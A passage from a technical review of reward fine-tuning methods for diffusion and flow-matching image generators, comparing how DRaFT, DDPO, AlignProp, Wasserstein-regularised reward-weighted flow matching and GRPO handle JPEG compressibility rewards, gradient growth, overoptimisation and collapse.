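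The likely cause is exploding gradients. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a matrix of derivatives at every step. If each multiplication enlarged the gradient by a fifth, it would be about 6 times larger after ten steps and about 9,000 times larger after fifty. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grew with K, and that for K above 30 its direction was almost unrelated to that of the gradient from the last step alone. Capping the size of the gradient helped full backpropagation but did not close the gap.

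Training only the last step is enough, even though the picture is nearly finished by then, because the same weights serve all 50 steps and a change learned at the last one affects the others. When Clark and colleagues used the trained weights for only the final few steps, the pictures hardly changed. They had to use them for 10 to 20 steps to get a substantial change.

The low-variance variant, DRaFT-LV, computes more than one reward gradient from each picture when K = 1. It adds a little noise to the finished picture, runs the last step again, and adds the new reward gradient to the original one. Doing this twice per picture made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, with roughly 10% more compute.

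Prabhudesai and colleagues reached a different conclusion about K. With full backpropagation, their model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same picture for every prompt, but very short chains also did poorly. Drawing K at random between 0 and 50 for each update gave a score of 3.30 on their preference reward, compared with 3.14 for K = 10 and 2.91 for K = 1. The two groups used different training settings, so the best K probably depends on the set-up.

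### From file size to reconstruction error

For compressibility, Clark and colleagues passed each picture through JPEG compression c and decompression d and rewarded a close match between input and output:

r(x) = −‖x − d(c(x))‖²

The reward measures how much of the picture JPEG destroys at a fixed compression ratio of 4×. Its formula does not include file size, which Black and colleagues' reward measured.

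Most of JPEG is already differentiable, since the colour conversion and the cosine transform are matrix multiplications. The exception is rounding, which is flat except where it jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against deepfakes, reports a gradient of exactly zero through standard JPEG. Its own version uses the straight-through trick, which rounds as usual in the forward pass but treats rounding as if it had changed nothing in the backward pass. With this version, every pixel received a gradient. *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (2017) gives the reason for keeping real rounding in the forward pass: a decoder network might learn to invert a smooth substitute and recover the information that rounding should have removed.

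Luo, Talebi and colleagues (2020), in *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff*, used a smooth substitute instead. Writing u for a coefficient divided by its step size and [u] for the nearest whole number, they replaced [u] with

[u] + (u − [u])³

The choice of rounding rule matters more for this reward than for most. The straight-through rule treats a small change in a coefficient as changing the reconstruction by the same amount. The difference between the original and the reconstruction is then treated as constant, so its gradient is zero, apart from the effects of reduced colour resolution and of clipping pixel values. Under the cubic rule, the gradient doesn't cancel, and it pulls each coefficient towards the nearest multiple of its quantization step. Clark and colleagues wrote their own JPEG in the numerical library JAX and do not specify how it treats rounding. Their training did simplify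 the pictures, so they presumably did not use a plain straight-through rule.

### When the two rewards agree

For many coefficients, the nearest multiple is zero, especially in the fine patterns of an ordinary picture. Pulling them to zero removes faint texture and leaves JPEG with less to store. Both rewards are high for a flat background and low for dense noise, so they should give similar rankings over the range of pictures that a generator usually makes.

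They can still disagree completely, as with a 512×512 mid-grey picture that has the finest checkerboard pattern added to every brightness block and is saved at quality 95, where the step for that pattern is 10. The table uses the same example code tables as the earlier calculation for a blank picture and ignores the rounding of pixels to whole numbers.

| Coefficient of the finest pattern | Stored as | Squared error per block | Bits per brightness block | File size |
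|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4.7 kB |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 4.7 kB |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 53 | about 29 kB |
| 34 | 3 | 16 | 53 | about 29 kB |

The file-size reward is equally high for the first two pictures and lower for the third. The reconstruction-error reward is equally high for the first and third, because JPEG reproduces a coefficient of 30 exactly, and lower for the second. Given a choice between coefficients of 4 and 30, the two rewards would push a generator in opposite directions.

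A more natural example is a detailed photograph that has already been saved as a JPEG and reopened. Its coefficients are already multiples of the quantization steps, so saving it again with the same settings and full colour resolution changes almost nothing. Its reconstruction error is therefore close to zero, even if the file is large. The blank picture is just one of many optima for this reward, some of which are full of detail.

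The disagreement is at least as large with the sign reversed. JPEG rounds a brightness coefficient just under half its quantisation step to zero, which causes nearly the largest error that rounding can. A faint texture made entirely of such coefficients would score close to the maximum for quantisation error in brightness, but its file would be as small as a blank picture's.

Clark and colleagues do not explain how they held the compression ratio at 4×. If the encoder adjusted its quantization steps for each picture to reach that ratio, every 512×512 picture took up about 197 kB, so file size could not distinguish between them. The reward would then measure how well a picture survives compression to that size. If the steps were the same for all pictures, 4× can only have been a typical value, and the example in the table applies directly.

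Researchers in image compression treat file size and error as separate and usually opposed, because coarser quantisation steps make the file smaller and the error larger. Luo and colleagues, who were tuning JPEG's quantisation tables, gave each its own term and weight in their training loss. Their differentiable estimate of file size had a correlation of 0.984 with the true size on 100 test pictures. This somewhat overstates the estimate's accuracy, since they also varied the quality setting from 10 to 90, which moves the estimated and true sizes together. Still, a usable gradient for an approximation of file size existed three years before DRaFT.

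Prabhudesai and colleagues introduced the third reward for compressible images within five months. They trained the vision model CLIP to predict Black and colleagues' file-size reward, then backpropagated through CLIP. Their reward is still based on file size, but it is only as reliable as CLIP's predictions.

### Results in both directions

The example pictures from DRaFT look much like those from DDPO. Training for compressibility gave single-colour backgrounds and subjects without fine detail, while reversing the sign filled both subject and background with intricate texture. Each run consisted of 2,000 updates of four pictures each and took about an hour and a half on four TPU chips.

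Clark and colleagues also trained one generator for incompressibility well past the useful point. Its pictures took on a strong high-frequency texture and lost much of their meaning, and one octopus had more than eight arms. Extra arms may help because each adds edges and suckers, which JPEG reproduces poorly. The octopus was still recognisable, whereas DDPO ended in pure static. It is impossible to tell from the pictures whether this difference came from the reward, the method or the length of training.

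They published no reconstruction errors or file sizes for these runs. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused the reward in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* and did report figures. They trained with each method for two hours on four A100 graphics cards, starting from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then shrank the pictures for 400 prompts to 224×224 pixels before scoring them. The comparison included their own method, DRTune, and an older one, ReFL, which stops sampling at a random step near the end and scores the network's estimate of the finished picture.

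| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Preference score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignProp | A random subset, mostly late | 0.0097 | 34.04 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last | 0.0088 | 39.02 |
| DRaFT-10 | The last 10 | 0.0073 | 37.62 |
| ReFL-20 | One of the last 20 | 0.0043 | 39.43 |
| DRTune | 5, evenly spaced over the run | 0.0038 | 40.63 |

DRaFT-10 had lower reconstruction error than DRaFT-LV but did worse on preference. The advantage of a very short chain, which Clark and colleagues established on learned rewards, did not carry over to JPEG in this test. Reaching further back may have helped because early sampling steps largely determine a picture's layout, and an empty background is partly a matter of layout. Wu and colleagues give no error for the untrained generator, so the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of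 them improved on it.

DRTune can train early steps because it blocks the gradient at the network's input. The gradient then travels back only through the sampler's own arithmetic, which multiplies it by a known number at each step. This removes the product of large matrices but not all of the growth. *ADT* (2025) shows that these numbers multiply to 1/αₜ for a common sampler, so a step where αₜ is 0.1 still receives a gradient ten times larger.

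### Turning the training down afterwards

With DDPO, the remedy for overoptimisation was to have a person choose an early checkpoint. With LoRA, the learned change can instead be scaled down. A layer trained with LoRA computes W₀x + BAx, where W₀ holds the original weights and BA the learned addition. Multiplying BA by a number α between 0 and 1 gives a generator between the original (α = 0) and the fully trained one (α = 1). In the examples from Clark and colleagues, the pictures change smoothly as α rises.

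They compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and with a KL penalty by training on HPSv2 and scoring the pictures with PickScore, a second predictor of human preferences. A generator that had merely exploited quirks of HPSv2 should score badly on PickScore. LoRA scaling kept the best balance between the two scores. It also needs only one training run for all values of α, whereas the KL penalty needs a separate run for each strength.

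This evidence is limited because both predictors are versions of the same CLIP model, so they may fail in the same ways, and because Clark and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the JPEG reward. The closest result for compressibility comes from Prabhudesai and colleagues, who averaged the LoRA weights of a compressibility model and an aesthetic model. An equal mixture gave the highest combined reward.

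The KL penalty in this comparison was also weak, because it was only a squared difference between the noise predictions of the old and new networks at the last step. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise penalties of this type because they act on how the sampler makes a picture, and can penalise changes that don't affect the range of finished pictures. They kept such a penalty and added a term computed from the finished pictures. With rewards for arranging objects correctly and for legible text, this preserved up to 29% more diversity at the same reward.

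### The claim of a 200-fold speed-up

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic reward more than 200 times faster than DDPO, using DDPO's 45 animal prompts. This reward was a predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. They plotted progress against the number of scored pictures, so a 200-fold speed-up would mean matching DDPO's score of 7.4 after about 250 pictures instead of 50,000. Under this reward DRaFT eventually collapsed to nearly identical pictures, so part of its faster progress was towards that collapse.

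The advantage was smaller in a test using a preference reward and identical hardware, where AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a score that took DDPO about 23 hours. There is no comparable speed ratio for JPEG because DRaFT and DDPO optimized different scores. A fair comparison would require measuring the file sizes of DRaFT's images or the reconstruction errors of DDPO's.

### Reward backpropagation in flow models, 2026

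Researchers have since applied the approach to flow-matching generators, whose samplers are also differentiable. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs the full sampler but sends the gradient back along a shortcut of two long leaps between randomly chosen steps, so it can train early steps with a fixed amount of memory.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, place DRaFT-LV, ReFL, DRTune and LeapAlign in a single framework. In this framework, the program first samples a picture without tracking gradients and saves every step, then recomputes a few of the steps with gradients and treats the rest as constants. The methods differ in which steps they recompute, how much weight they give each step, whether the gradient may pass from a later step to an earlier one, and whether the reward model scores the actual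 picture or a one-step estimate of it. DRaFT-LV recomputes only the last step, passes no gradient between steps, and uses the one-step estimate.

The framework produced three new combinations, each of which lets the gradient pass between steps at most once. On the generator FLUX.1-dev, DRaFT-LV raised the preference score used in training from 0.302 to 0.390, while LeapAlign reached 0.406 and the best new method reached 0.413. On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects, colours and positions, DRaFT-LV scored 68.3, higher than the other three older methods, and the best new method scored 69.9. Scoring the actual picture instead of an estimate improved both ReFL and DRTune on all five quality measures. LeapAlign's training reward sometimes collapsed when its shortcut ended far from the real picture.

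Wang and colleagues trained only on a preference reward, so their ranking may not hold for JPEG, just as the ranking of DRaFT's variants did not in 2024. In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that gradient-based and black-box methods are more similar than they appear, and differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of higher reward and how strongly they follow it at each step. But gradient-based methods still need a reward with a gradient. The true size of a JPEG file has none, and Liang and colleagues leave such rewards to future work.

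## Flow matching with a penalty for leaving the reference model, 2025

JPEG file size has no gradient, so DRaFT can't use it as a reward, and a plain flow-matching model's sampler doesn't add the fresh noise at every step that DDPO needs. In *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead used the idea behind reward-weighted regression to train such a model on Black and colleagues' compressibility reward. They also worked out what repeated weighting does to an unconstrained generator, and added a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

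### Why a picture's probability is costly to compute

Because a plain flow sampler is random only in its initial noise, a policy gradient would need the probability density of the finished picture. In principle a program can compute it. As the velocity field carries a point along, it also carries the neighbouring points, and the density falls where they spread out and rises where they crowd together. Adding up these changes along the path between the picture (t = 0) and its noise (t = 1) gives

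log p(x₀) = log p(x₁) + ∫ div v(xₜ, t) dt, with t from 0 to 1

The divergence, div v, is the rate at which neighbouring points spread. It adds up how fast each component of the velocity changes with its own coordinate. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 coordinates, so computing the divergence exactly takes about 3,072 backward passes through the network at every step of the path. Hutchinson's estimator, a standard shortcut, needs only one backward pass along a random direction, but it is correct only on average. Training would then have to differentiate the whole calculation again with respect to the network's weights.

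Fan and colleagues go further and write that the step-by-step formulation behind DDPO does not apply to flow models, and that these models have no useful bound on the log probability. Both statements are too strong. Passaro and colleagues describe how adding noise to a flow sampler gives it step densities, and how the flow-matching loss, suitably weighted over time, is a bound on the log probability. The argument about compute does hold for the exact density of a sampler without noise.

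### Weighting the training loss

Fan and colleagues avoid the density altogether by applying reward-weighted regression to the flow-matching loss, with a weight w for each generated picture:

loss = E[ w(x₀)·‖v_θ(xₜ, t) − (ε − x₀)‖² ]

A picture with weight 2 contributes as much to this average as two copies with weight 1. If the generated pictures have distribution q, the weighted loss on q is therefore equal, up to a constant factor, to the ordinary loss on w(x)·q(x)/Z. A network that perfectly minimises the ordinary loss generates the distribution it trained on, so one that perfectly minimises the weighted loss would generate w(x)·q(x)/Z.

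Weights cannot be negative, so minus the file size cannot be used as a weight directly. Fan and colleagues instead use w = exp(τ·r) in their experiments, where r is the reward and τ corresponds to 1/β in the KL-regularised optimum described earlier.

The offline form of the method draws every training picture from the original generator, which amounts to a single reweighting. The online form draws them from the current generator, so each reweighting builds on the last. In a test that rewarded even numbers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the online form reached a higher average reward.

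### Where repeated rounds lead

After one perfect round the distribution is proportional to w·q. The second round multiplies this by w again, and by induction the distribution after N rounds is

q_N(x) = w(x)^N·q(x) / Z_N

For the highest-scoring picture x* and any other picture x, the ratio of the probability of x to that of x* is its starting value times (w(x)/w(x*))^N. Since w(x)/w(x*) is below one, the ratio shrinks towards zero as N grows. Fan and colleagues conclude that the generator ends up producing a single picture.

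This can happen quickly in the earlier example with three sorts of picture. With w = exp(r/20 kB), N rounds have the same effect as one round with β = (20/N) kB.

| Perfect rounds | Equivalent β | Detailed (120 kB) | Plain (60 kB) | Near-blank (20 kB) | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 60% | 39% | 1% | 96 kB |
| 1 | 20 kB | 6% | 79% | 15% | 58 kB |
| 2 | 10 kB | 0.2% | 42% | 58% | 37 kB |
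| 3 | 6.7 kB | 0.002% | 9% | 91% | 24 kB |
| 4 | 5 kB | 0.00001% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 21 kB |

Each round multiplies the odds of a near-blank picture against a plain one by e², or about 7.4. Plain pictures become more common in the first round only because they replace detailed ones, and after that they become less common. A smaller τ slows the process but doesn't change the end result.

Fan and colleagues also show that each round solves a KL-penalised problem in which the penalty is for leaving the previous round's generator, not the original one. Much like the clipping rule in DDPO, this penalty limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the original generator.

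The conclusion about a single picture holds only if the reward has a unique maximum, and file size does not quite have one. Every picture that rounds to the same JPEG coefficients gives the same file, so many almost identical grey rectangles share the maximum reward. In the limit, the generator would keep producing all of them, in the same proportions relative to each other as the original model did. A viewer would still see this as collapse, but the generator need not collapse if very different pictures can maximise the reward.

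### What perfect learning leaves out

The theorem assumes that the network learns the reweighted distribution perfectly in every round. In the published pseudocode, a round is one update on one batch, and the batches in the experiments held 64 pictures. If near-blank pictures have a probability of 1%, just over half of the batches contain none, and updates on those batches cannot reward them. A picture with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in 15,600 batches. N in the formula is therefore not the number of updates, and the table cannot be used to estimate how long a real collapse takes.

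Real networks also make errors, and online training feeds these errors back in as training data. In the ideal case, the average reward can never fall from one round to the next, because further weighting raises it at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. But on Stable Diffusion, Black and colleagues' reward-weighted regression did worse when the rounds became very short. The theorem correctly describes the direction in which repeated weighting pushes a generator, but experiments are needed to show how far a given network moves in that direction.

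### The Wasserstein distance and its bound

To keep the generator near the original, Fan and colleagues chose the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂. Its square is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another, when moving a picture costs the squared distance it travels:

W₂²(p, p_ref) = min E[ ‖x − y‖² ]

The minimum is over all ways of pairing pictures x from p with pictures y from p_ref.

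Unlike KL divergence, the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂ depends on how much the pictures differ. Suppose the reference model makes two pictures equally often and training raises the share of the first to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.37 whatever the pictures look like, while W₂² is 0.4 times the squared distance between them. If training instead brightens both pictures very slightly, W₂ is tiny but the KL divergence is infinite, because the reference model never makes exactly those pictures.

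According to *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026), training under a Wasserstein penalty moves each picture slightly towards higher reward, possibly making it unrealistic. On MNIST with a reward for brightness, for example, the background would turn grey while the digits stayed the same. A KL penalty keeps pictures realistic but lets probability move between very different kinds of picture.

No one can compute W₂ directly for a large generator, so Fan and colleagues use an upper bound. They start the new model and the reference model from the same noise and follow both paths. The gap between the paths can grow because the two velocities differ at a given point, or because the paths have already separated and the reference velocity is different in the two places. If L limits how fast the reference velocity changes with position, the result is

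W₂²(p_θ, p_ref) ≤ e^(2L)·∫ E[ ‖v_θ(xₜ, t) − v_ref(xₜ, t)‖² ] dt

Pairing pictures that came from the same noise is only one possible pairing, and the best one can only be cheaper, hence the inequality.

*Generative bootstrap processes* (2026) credits a bound of this form to Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2023). The bound can be very loose, since the factor e^(2L) is about 7 for L = 1 and about 22,000 for L = 5. *Error Bounds for Flow Matching Methods* (2023) calls exponential dependence on L undesirable because a trained network may have a large L. *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which this dependence is unavoidable.

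The training loss drops the exponential factor and keeps the velocity difference, with a coefficient α:

loss = E[ w(x₀)·‖v_θ − (ε − x₀)‖² + α·‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ]

This penalty is named after Wasserstein distance, but Passaro and colleagues point out that most reward-training methods use the same squared velocity difference as a stand-in for KL divergence. For a sampler with normally distributed steps, the penalty is also an upper bound on the KL divergence if it is suitably weighted over time. The contrast that *Weighted Adjoint Matching* draws between the two distances therefore applies to their exact values, and it is unclear which of them the penalty resembles more in practice.

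### What the penalty does to the optimum

For a given noisy picture, the loss is a sum of squares, so its minimum is a weighted average:

v = (w̄·v_w + α·v_ref) / (w̄ + α)

Here w̄ is the average weight of the generated pictures that could have led to that noisy picture, and v_w is their reward-weighted average velocity. With α = 0 the network follows v_w alone, and as α grows it moves back toward the reference model.

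Fan and colleagues give a different formula, for the distribution after N rounds:

q_N(x) ∝ w(x)^N·q(x)·exp(−λ·ΣDₙ₋₁(x))

The constant λ is proportional to α, and Dₙ₋₁(x) is the squared difference in velocity between the generator before round n and the reference model, averaged over noisy versions of x. This result is much weaker than the collapse theorem. Its proof assumes that a picture's probability falls exponentially with its training loss, which does not follow from minimising the loss. The formula also disagrees with the actual loss in the first round. Training starts from the reference model, so D₀ is zero and the formula gives the same first round for every α, whereas in the actual loss a very large α prevents that round from changing anything.

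Even if the formula holds, it does not rule out collapse. If the velocity difference stops changing, each round multiplies the distribution by the same factor, and the argument from the unpenalised case still applies, with the reward minus a penalty in place of the reward. The generator keeps its variety only if the penalty rises for whichever pictures it begins to overproduce. This may well happen, but Fan and colleagues do not prove it.

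### The compression experiment

For the file-size reward, Fan and colleagues used a small flow-matching model that takes no prompt and was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten categories. They set τ to 1, varied α from 0 to 1, and plotted the final reward and the final distance from the reference model for each value of α. Each run took two to three days on one A10 graphics card.

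As α rose, the final reward fell and the generator stayed closer to the original. The reward axis runs from −1.3 to −0.7, or from 1.3 kB to 0.7 kB per file in Black and colleagues' units, and the distance axis runs from 0 to 0.12. The paper shows samples at α = 0, 0.5 and 10 next to samples from the original model. Fan and colleagues describe the generator trained without the penalty (α = 0) as having collapsed to an extremely greedy solution, and the one at α = 10 as close to the original.

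At this resolution, much of a JPEG file is overhead. With the example code tables and colour at half resolution, a blank 32×32 picture needs 16 bytes for its blocks, plus roughly 0.6 kB for tables and headers that training cannot remove. The best possible reward is therefore about −0.6. The seemingly modest drop from 1.3 kB to 0.7 kB would cut the bytes that describe the picture from about 0.7 kB to 0.1 kB, so pictures at the top of the reward axis are already close to blank.

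The distance curve is less informative because Fan and colleagues estimated W₂ by its upper bound, which is computed from the same velocity difference that α penalises. Penalising a quantity more heavily normally lowers it, so the curve mostly confirms that the optimiser works. They published no separate measure of variety for CIFAR-10, and W₂ does not measure variety. A generator that makes only one picture is still at a finite W₂ distance from the reference model, so the penalty discourages collapse but does not rule it out.

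They did measure variety on Stable Diffusion 3, a large flow-matching model, using the prompt "a cat in the sky". The reward was the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and variety was the average distance between the pictures' CLIP features. The comparison included RAFT and ReFT, two older methods, which in this experiment also trained on the generator's own output.

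| Method | CLIP score, no penalty | CLIP score, α = 1 | Variety, no penalty | Variety, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 33.63 | 35.46 | 3.47 | 4.21 |
| RAFT | 29.30 | 30.88 | 2.05 | 2.81 |
| ReFT | 29.32 | 32.03 | 3.26 | 3.63 |

The original model scored 28.69 with a variety of 4.78. The penalty preserved variety with all three methods, which is the best evidence in the paper that it helps. It also raised the reward, whereas on CIFAR-10 it lowered it. With perfect learning, runs without the penalty would end with the highest reward. Here, those runs evidently lost variety before they found the best pictures, so the penalty may have helped by keeping the search broad. Each figure is an average over only 64 pictures.

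### Whether the coefficient gives control

Fan and colleagues describe their method as controllable, with τ setting the speed of training and α the point where it ends. This improves on DDPO, where the outcome depended on when a person stopped the run. If a penalised run settles at a stable balance, stopping it a little late does no harm.

The curve shows how much reward the model gains at a given distance from the reference model, but not which α to use. Neither axis measures whether a picture still contains a recognisable frog. Fan and colleagues advise starting with a small α and a fairly large τ, then trying other values of α until the result suits the user. The user is still selecting by eye, now among finished runs instead of checkpoints, and each additional value of α takes days of computing on CIFAR-10.

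They also give a formula for the best coefficient, λ, as τ times the average reward divided by the average velocity difference. For file size, λ is negative because the reward is negative. Adding a constant to every reward would make λ positive without changing which pictures are better, so the formula cannot identify a best trade-off.

A value of α that works for one task does not carry over to another, because its effect depends on its size relative to the weights w, not the reward itself. On CIFAR-10 at τ = 1, files of 0.7 to 1.3 kB have weights of about 0.5 to 0.27, so α = 1 gives the reference velocity two to four times the influence of the reward-weighted one. In the three-picture example, a 120 kB picture has a weight of exp(−6), or 0.0025, so the same α would give the reference velocity 400 times the influence. Dividing each weight by the batch total removes the dependence on the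 reward's zero point, but Fan and colleagues found that this form usually learned too slowly when batches were small.

Later work has kept the penalty and tried to improve on its fixed coefficient. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) adopts the same bound, with its own α, to prevent the same collapse. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that any single global penalty slows the rise in reward if it is strong and risks collapse if it is weak. Fan, Wei and colleagues, in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, replace α with α₀ − A, where A is the picture's advantage, so that good pictures get a weaker penalty. They also replace the weight w with A, which lets training push the generator away from bad pictures, something reward-weighted regression cannot do.

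On Stable Diffusion 3 and a broader set of prompts, this method reached a CLIP score of 32.97 and a variety score of 5.13. The fixed penalty reached 31.42 and 3.86, and the original model had 29.27 and 5.08. Because the new method changes both the weights and the penalty, the comparison does not show which change helped.

The adaptive rule still leaves the main choice to the user. For a single generated picture, the two terms of the new loss are smallest when the velocity is

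v_ref + (A/α₀)·(ε − x₀ − v_ref)

The advantage sets the direction and relative size of the change, and α₀ sets how far every picture moves the generator from the reference model. The image experiments used an α₀ of 1 and clipped advantages to between −1 and 1.

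## Opposed file-size rewards as a check on a training method, 2025

Black and colleagues rewarded small files and, separately, large ones to see how each reward changed the pictures. In *UniRL-Zero*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the same two rewards to test new training code quickly before a longer experiment on following prompts. They say that opposed rewards help to isolate implementation factors. If file size falls when small files are rewarded and rises when large files are, the code is probably applying the reward as intended.

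### The model and the two runs

In UniRL-Zero, the language model Qwen2.5-VL 3B extracts features from the prompt, and a small connecting network passes them to an image generator built on SANA-1.6B, which makes pictures of 1024×1024 pixels. Wang and colleagues kept the language model frozen while they trained this base system on 1.8 million captioned pictures and 1.3 million editing examples. The generator is a flow-matching model, because it learns the velocity along a straight line between picture and noise, though they call it a diffusion model.

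The system can combine its two networks in several ways. In one, the language model outputs a critique of a picture and a request for another. The file-size test used the simplest arrangement that produces pictures, in which the language model only encodes the prompt.

File size fell progressively in the run that rewarded compressibility and rose in the run that rewarded incompressibility. Wang and colleagues published example pictures from both runs but did not report the file sizes in kilobytes, prompts, group size, number of updates or penalty strength. The direction of change is enough to test the code, but it can't show whether the method changes file size faster or further than DDPO does. File sizes from the two methods would not be directly comparable anyway, since a blank picture at this resolution already takes about 17 kB, against 4.7 kB at 512×512.

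### Why the sampler needs added noise

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers first developed for language models. Like DDPO, it is a policy gradient method, so it needs the probability density of each sampling step. A plain flow sampler has no such density, because each step has only one possible outcome. If training changes the weights slightly, the old outcome becomes impossible rather than slightly less likely, so the ratio between new and old probabilities has no meaning.

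Wang and colleagues make each step random by going backwards first. For a step of length h, the sampler adds enough fresh noise to move the picture from t to t + D, and then follows the predicted velocity v from there to t − h:

xₜ₋ₕ = (1 − D/(1 − t))·xₜ − (h + D)·v + √(2D·t/(1 − t))·ε

Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution whose mean, but not spread, depends on the network. DDPO relies on this property. In the published code, D is half of h. Halfway through a run of ten equal steps, t is 0.5, h is 0.1 and D is 0.05, so the new picture is 0.9 times the old one, minus 0.15 times the velocity, plus fresh noise with a spread of 0.32.

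The formula is exact only for very short steps. In this example, the picture at t = 0.4 has noise with a spread of 0.44 instead of the 0.40 the network was trained on, because the sampler estimates the velocity before adding the fresh noise and so removes none of it. At t = 1, where sampling starts, the formula gives infinite noise, so the code uses 0.9931 in place of 1 in the denominators.

This sampler is mathematically equivalent to the one in Flow-GRPO, an earlier 2025 method that later work commonly uses as a baseline. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without converting the sampler to a noisy one, by reinterpreting the noisy versions of GRPO as a form of learning from the distances between samples.

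### Comparing pictures within a group

DDPO scored fewer pictures per round than it had prompts, so it had to keep running averages for each animal. GRPO makes several pictures for the same prompt in the same round and compares them with one another. For a group of G pictures with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of picture i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The program needs no stored history or second network to predict the expected reward, but it must generate many pictures per prompt. In an example from verl-omni's *Flow-GRPO* (2026), a guide to using that method in Bytedance's training library, each round draws 32 prompts, makes 16 pictures for each (512 in all), and then updates the weights twice. To save compute, training covers only two sampling steps per picture.

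GRPO assigns each picture's advantage to every step that led to it, then uses the same probability ratios and clipping as DDPO-IS. UniRL-Zero also adds a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Because the advantages have no units, multiplying every file size by ten would not change the balance between reward and penalty.

### The pair in an invented group

Suppose the generator makes four pictures for one prompt, with files of 80, 100, 110 and 150 kB. The mean is 110 kB. The squared deviations are 900, 100, 0 and 1,600, which average 650, so the standard deviation is about 25.5 kB.

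| File size | Difference from the mean | Advantage, large files rewarded | Advantage, small files rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kB | −30 kB | −1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 kB | −10 kB | −0.39 | 0.39 |
| 110 kB | 0 kB | 0 | 0 |
| 150 kB | 40 kB | 1.57 | −1.57 |

The last two columns are exact negatives of each other. This would not be true for opposed rewards that are not negations, such as some in later work.

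At the first update, the generator is identical to both the old generator and the reference model. Every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect, and the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. The only remaining term is the sum of each picture's advantage times the gradient of the log density of the steps that produced it. Reversing the sign of every advantage reverses the sign of this sum, so two runs given the same four pictures would begin with exactly opposite updates. In practice, each run draws its own noise, so the updates are opposite only on average.

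After that the two runs are no longer symmetric. The run for small files might now produce pictures of 70, 90, 95 and 125 kB, and the run for large files pictures of 95, 115, 130 and 180 kB, so they train on different pictures. The KL penalty pulls both runs back towards the same reference model instead of reversing with the reward. File size also has a minimum a little above zero and a maximum much further from the starting size. Two correct runs can therefore end at very different distances from the starting point, as Black and colleagues' released checkpoints suggest, so an uneven result is not in itself a sign of a fault.

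### Faults that the pair can expose

Wang and colleagues do not list the faults they had in mind. Because the two runs have opposed rewards, several common faults would each leave a recognisable pattern in the runs' average file sizes.

| State of the training code | Run for small files | Run for large files |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Falls | Rises |
| Wrong sign in the update rule | Rises | Falls |
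| Wrong sign in one of the two scores | Moves the same way as the other run | Moves the same way as the other run |
| Reward never reaches the weights | No consistent change | No consistent change |
| Drift stronger than the reward | Moves with the drift | Moves with the drift |

The fourth row includes the case where the program matches scores to the wrong pictures, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. The advantages then look normal and the weights still change, but the updates cancel on average because the scores are unrelated to the steps they multiply.

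The second run is most useful when training changes file size regardless of the reward, for example by blurring every picture. Suppose the untrained generator averages 110 kB, the run rewarded for small files ends at 70 kB, and the run rewarded for large files ends at 100 kB. These results suggest that training shrank files by about 25 kB whatever the reward was, and that the reward moved file size by about 15 kB in each direction. This split assumes both runs respond equally strongly to the reward, which is reasonable only early in training.

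According to the current verl-omni guide, the JPEG scorer in Bytedance's library rewards pictures that are harder to compress. But the scoring function in Bytedance's published code uses the compressibility reward, which favours pictures that are easier to compress. Someone who followed the guide hoping for rich texture would get emptier pictures. The reward curve would not reveal the mistake, because training raises whatever number the function returns. A check of this kind therefore has to plot file size in kilobytes.

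### Faults that it cannot expose

A generator can pass the test without using its prompts, because the reward depends only on file size. If a bug scrambled every prompt before it reached the generator, file size could still fall in one run and rise in the other. A compression reward is useful as a neutral control in a study of bias partly because it does not depend on the prompt, but for the same reason it leaves a large part of the system unchecked when used to test text-to-image code.

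File size is also an unusually easy signal to learn from. Almost any two pictures differ by at least a few bytes, so nearly every group contains better and worse examples. Many useful rewards are sparser. Suppose a reward is 1 when a picture gets every detail of a difficult prompt right and 0 otherwise, and the untrained generator succeeds 2% of the time. About 72% of groups of 16 would contain no success, so every advantage in them would be zero. Even with code that works well for file size, a generator might learn almost nothing from such a reward.

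File size does cause the opposite difficulty, in which a group's rewards are nearly but not quite equal. Four files of 100.0, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.2 kB have advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, close to those of the group above, although the files hardly differ in size. Once a generator rewarded for small files was producing near-blank rectangles, differences of a few bytes would still affect its training as strongly as large differences. Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforce Adjoint Matching*, avoid this by dividing by a standard deviation pooled over all the groups in a training step. If the pooled figure were 25 kB, the advantages in this group would be about −0.004, 0, 0 and 0.004.

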